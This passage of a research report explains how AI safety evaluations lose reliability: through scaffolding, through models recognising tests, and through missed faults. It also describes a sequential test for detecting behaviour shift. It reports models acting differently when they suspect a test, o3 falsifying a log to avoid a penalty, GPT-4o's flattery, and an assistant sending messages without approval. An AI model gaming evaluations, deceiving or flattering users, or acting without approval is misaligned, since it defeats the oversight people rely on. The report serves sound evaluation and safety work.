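A proxy can also become unreliable even when nobody has trained against it and the model hasn't changed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four public safety tests, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One added reasoning steps, one used several agents, and one, called map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate workers and combined their answers. The main study had 60,112 scored answers.

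The first two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer in every 14. Much of this drop seems to come from a change in the format of the questions. The step that split up the questions usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the workers answered in their own words, and a final step turned their answers into a choice. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had recognisable options before the split, but no worker received recognisable options for more than five.

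In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, scores were 19.6 points higher for sycophancy and 4.8 points higher for bias, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free-form ones, so these gaps reflect the combined effect of changing the question format and the scoring method. They do not show that the models had become safer or less safe.

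The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A buyer who compared the two using direct questions could therefore choose the wrong one for a map-reduce product. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval, from 0 to 0.879, is too wide to support a release decision.

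Opus 4.6 helped build the study's software, which is a reason to repeat the study independently, although the map-reduce result held when Gringras excluded that model. The tests also cover only fairly mild faults, and format may affect deliberate deception differently.

The email company could have a similar problem if it replaced its single assistant with a planner and several workers. A user might write, "Answer the supplier, but show me the reply first." If the planner passes on only "answer the supplier", the worker will send an unapproved message, although the same model would have waited if it had seen the full request. A proxy run on the old set-up would not detect this.

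Before such a change, the company should run the same model on the same tasks in both set-ups. Eleven tasks are too few. If the assistant behaves well in 80% of tasks in the current set-up, the company needs about 530 tasks in each set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 7.3 percentage points. It should also read what each worker receives, because a handful of tasks may be enough to reveal a missing condition.

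### When the model recognises the test

Recognising a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is different from saying so and from acting on it, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out. A developer who counts only unprompted mentions of a test can mistake a rise in awareness for a fall. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

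Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested in its models' internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the company found signs of this awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure alone does not show which way to correct the audit's results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

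People commonly assume that models behave better when they know they are being tested, and some evidence supports this. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes were unsafe when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. Awareness may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard may be both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites stronger evidence from two experiments. In one, awareness raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate, and in the other, reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour less common. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

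By contrast, OpenAI's results from late 2026 suggest that models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. OpenAI's post on measuring alignment also reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Metagaming is OpenAI's term for reasoning, outside the task's scenario, about how somebody might grade or oversee the model. It is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can think about a monitor without considering whether it is in a test.

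Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. When the researchers told a model only that it was being tested, its results did not change significantly. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. In an episode from *SayDo* that fits this account, a model controlling a robot suspected it was being tested and considered that refusing to pour a liquid might be the right response. But it concluded that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

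The experiment with stated objectives is more convincing than the comparison with real use, because models would do worse in the tests even without knowing they were being tested if the warnings there were harder to interpret than those in real work. The findings also concern models that try to do what they think somebody wants. A model that was hiding a harmful aim would have a reason to behave better during a test if it correctly guessed the test's purpose.

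Developers therefore cannot assume that the real failure rate is higher or lower than the measured one. The scores are still somewhat useful, because OpenAI found that models with better test results tended to do better in production too, but they can rank two models in the wrong order. In an invented example, one version of the email assistant sends unapproved messages in 10% of test tasks and 2% of real ones, because it treats the test as a measure of speed. Another version sends them in 6% of test tasks and 4% of real ones. Developers who relied on the test would choose the second version, which fails twice as often in real use.

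The company can check for this by running its proxy in three forms: one with no hint of its purpose, one described as a test of getting approval, and one described as a test of finishing quickly. If the assistant waits for approval in 80%, 95% and 60% of tasks respectively, its guess about the purpose could be moving the score by as much as 35 points. The company should then make the tasks more realistic or use replayed conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models take replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as they do real ones. The company should also repeat the check for each new model.

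Training a model not to mention tests is a poor remedy. OpenAI warns that training directly against reasoning about oversight may only teach a model to avoid detection. During one stage of training, OpenAI's o3 went from mentioning that it was being tested in 2% of alignment tests to 20.6%, although that stage included no alignment tasks. In one of these tests, a model must decide whether to falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that stage and release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

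### The GPT-4o release and faults outside the test

A proxy can work as intended and still miss a new fault that it was never meant to measure. This happened with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations and a small user trial both favoured the update, but some expert testers said the model's manner felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the evaluation and trial results. It had no release test for sycophancy that could have measured what the testers had noticed.

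After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to letting behavioural problems block a release even when user trial results looked good. The tests address a repeat of the same fault, but the second commitment matters more for faults that nobody has named yet, because it gives testers' impressions some weight before anyone has a measurement.

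Checking the existing evaluations against more models with planted behaviours would have helped only if someone had thought to plant flattery. The new reward based on users' ratings was an earlier warning, and a developer who introduces such a reward should ask what else it could encourage. If testers say a model feels off, the developer can give the old and new versions the same prompts and ask people who don't know which is which to describe the difference.

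### A running test for changes in behaviour

A developer that can score a behaviour can check with little effort whether an update has changed it. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares an old and a new model one prompt at a time and stops as soon as the evidence of a change is strong enough. The test needs only the models' answers, so an outside evaluator can run it if the old version is still available or somebody has kept its answers.

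The test works like a series of bets that the behaviour has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, a grader scores both models' answers between 0 and 1, and the wealth changes as follows:

W_t = W_(t−1) · [1 + φ(b_t) − φ(b′_t)]/e^ε

Here b_t is the old model's score on prompt t and b′_t is the new model's. The function φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier pairs of scores to find a difference between the models. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so the wealth cannot become negative. The tolerance ε sets how large a change the developer is willing to ignore.

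The test signals a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate, so the threshold for a 5% rate is 20. If the behaviour has not changed by more than the tolerance, no betting strategy increases the wealth on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the result after every prompt, which would raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test.

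Suppose the old email assistant asks for approval in 90% of test tasks and the new one in only 70%. An answer scores 1 if the assistant asks and 0 if it does not. Suppose also that the network has already learned to give φ(1) = 0.2 and φ(0) = −0.2, and that the tolerance is zero. When only the old assistant asks, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4. When only the new one asks, it shrinks to 0.6 of its value, and otherwise it stays the same. If the two assistants' answers are independent, the average growth in the logarithm of the wealth is

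0.27 · ln 1.4 + 0.07 · ln 0.6 = 0.055

per task. Reaching 20 takes about ln 20/0.055, or 54 tasks. With a tolerance of 0.02, it takes about 85. A real test needs more, because the network starts without knowing what to bet on.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning and saved ten altered versions of each. An automated service scored the answers for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive language. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for the more altered ones. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

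They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to safety. With the tolerance set to the difference produced by changing the model's sampling settings, the test detected all five versions in every run. One version, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. In a separate comparison of translation quality, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

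As that last result shows, the test detects improvements as well as deterioration, so somebody still has to find out what changed. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because the 5% limit applies only to false alarms. The chance of missing a real change depends on its size and the number of prompts.

Changes in rare behaviours still take many prompts to detect. If the rate of unapproved messages rose from 1 to 3 in 100,000, even a bettor who knew both rates would typically need about 570,000 prompts. Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed for isolated changes, such as a behaviour with a secret trigger, and that deception is hard to score from a prompt and an answer. The toxicity score would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery either. The email company should run the test on several broad measures, such as how often the assistant acts without asking,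 agrees with the user or claims to have finished. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% when testing ten measures at once, it should divide the 5% by ten and use a bound of 200 for each.

### Events that should trigger a new check

A proxy can lose sensitivity without any visible event, so the company should also check it on a schedule. Twice a year, it could plant the behaviour in ten new models, using methods it has not used before, and run the proxy on them. This costs $5,000 plus the training. It could investigate whenever the proxy misses the behaviour in three or more models. This rule would detect a fall in sensitivity to 0.5 about 95% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 7% of the time if sensitivity were still 0.9.

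The company should validate the proxy again, on new planted models and controls, before relying on it after any of these events:

- The proxy's tasks, close copies of them or a detailed description of the test have entered the training data. The company should replace the tasks as well.
- The company has used the proxy's result as a reward, or has repeatedly adjusted training to improve it.
- The assistant has a new base model, scaffold, set of tools or standing instructions.
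- The grader, its instructions or the format of the answers has changed.
- The assistant recognises the test more often, or its score depends more on the purpose that the prompt states.
- Proxy results and audit results have moved in different directions.

Other events call for a full audit of the assistant, even if it passes the proxy:

- Training includes a new reward signal or a new kind of data that could affect behaviour widely.
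- The assistant can take a new kind of action, such as sending messages when it could previously only draft them.
- The company plans to offer the assistant to a new group of users or for work with much higher stakes.
- A serious failure occurs in use, in a version that passed the proxy.
- The test for changes in behaviour raises an alarm that nobody can explain.
- Several testers independently report that something is wrong, even if they cannot say what.
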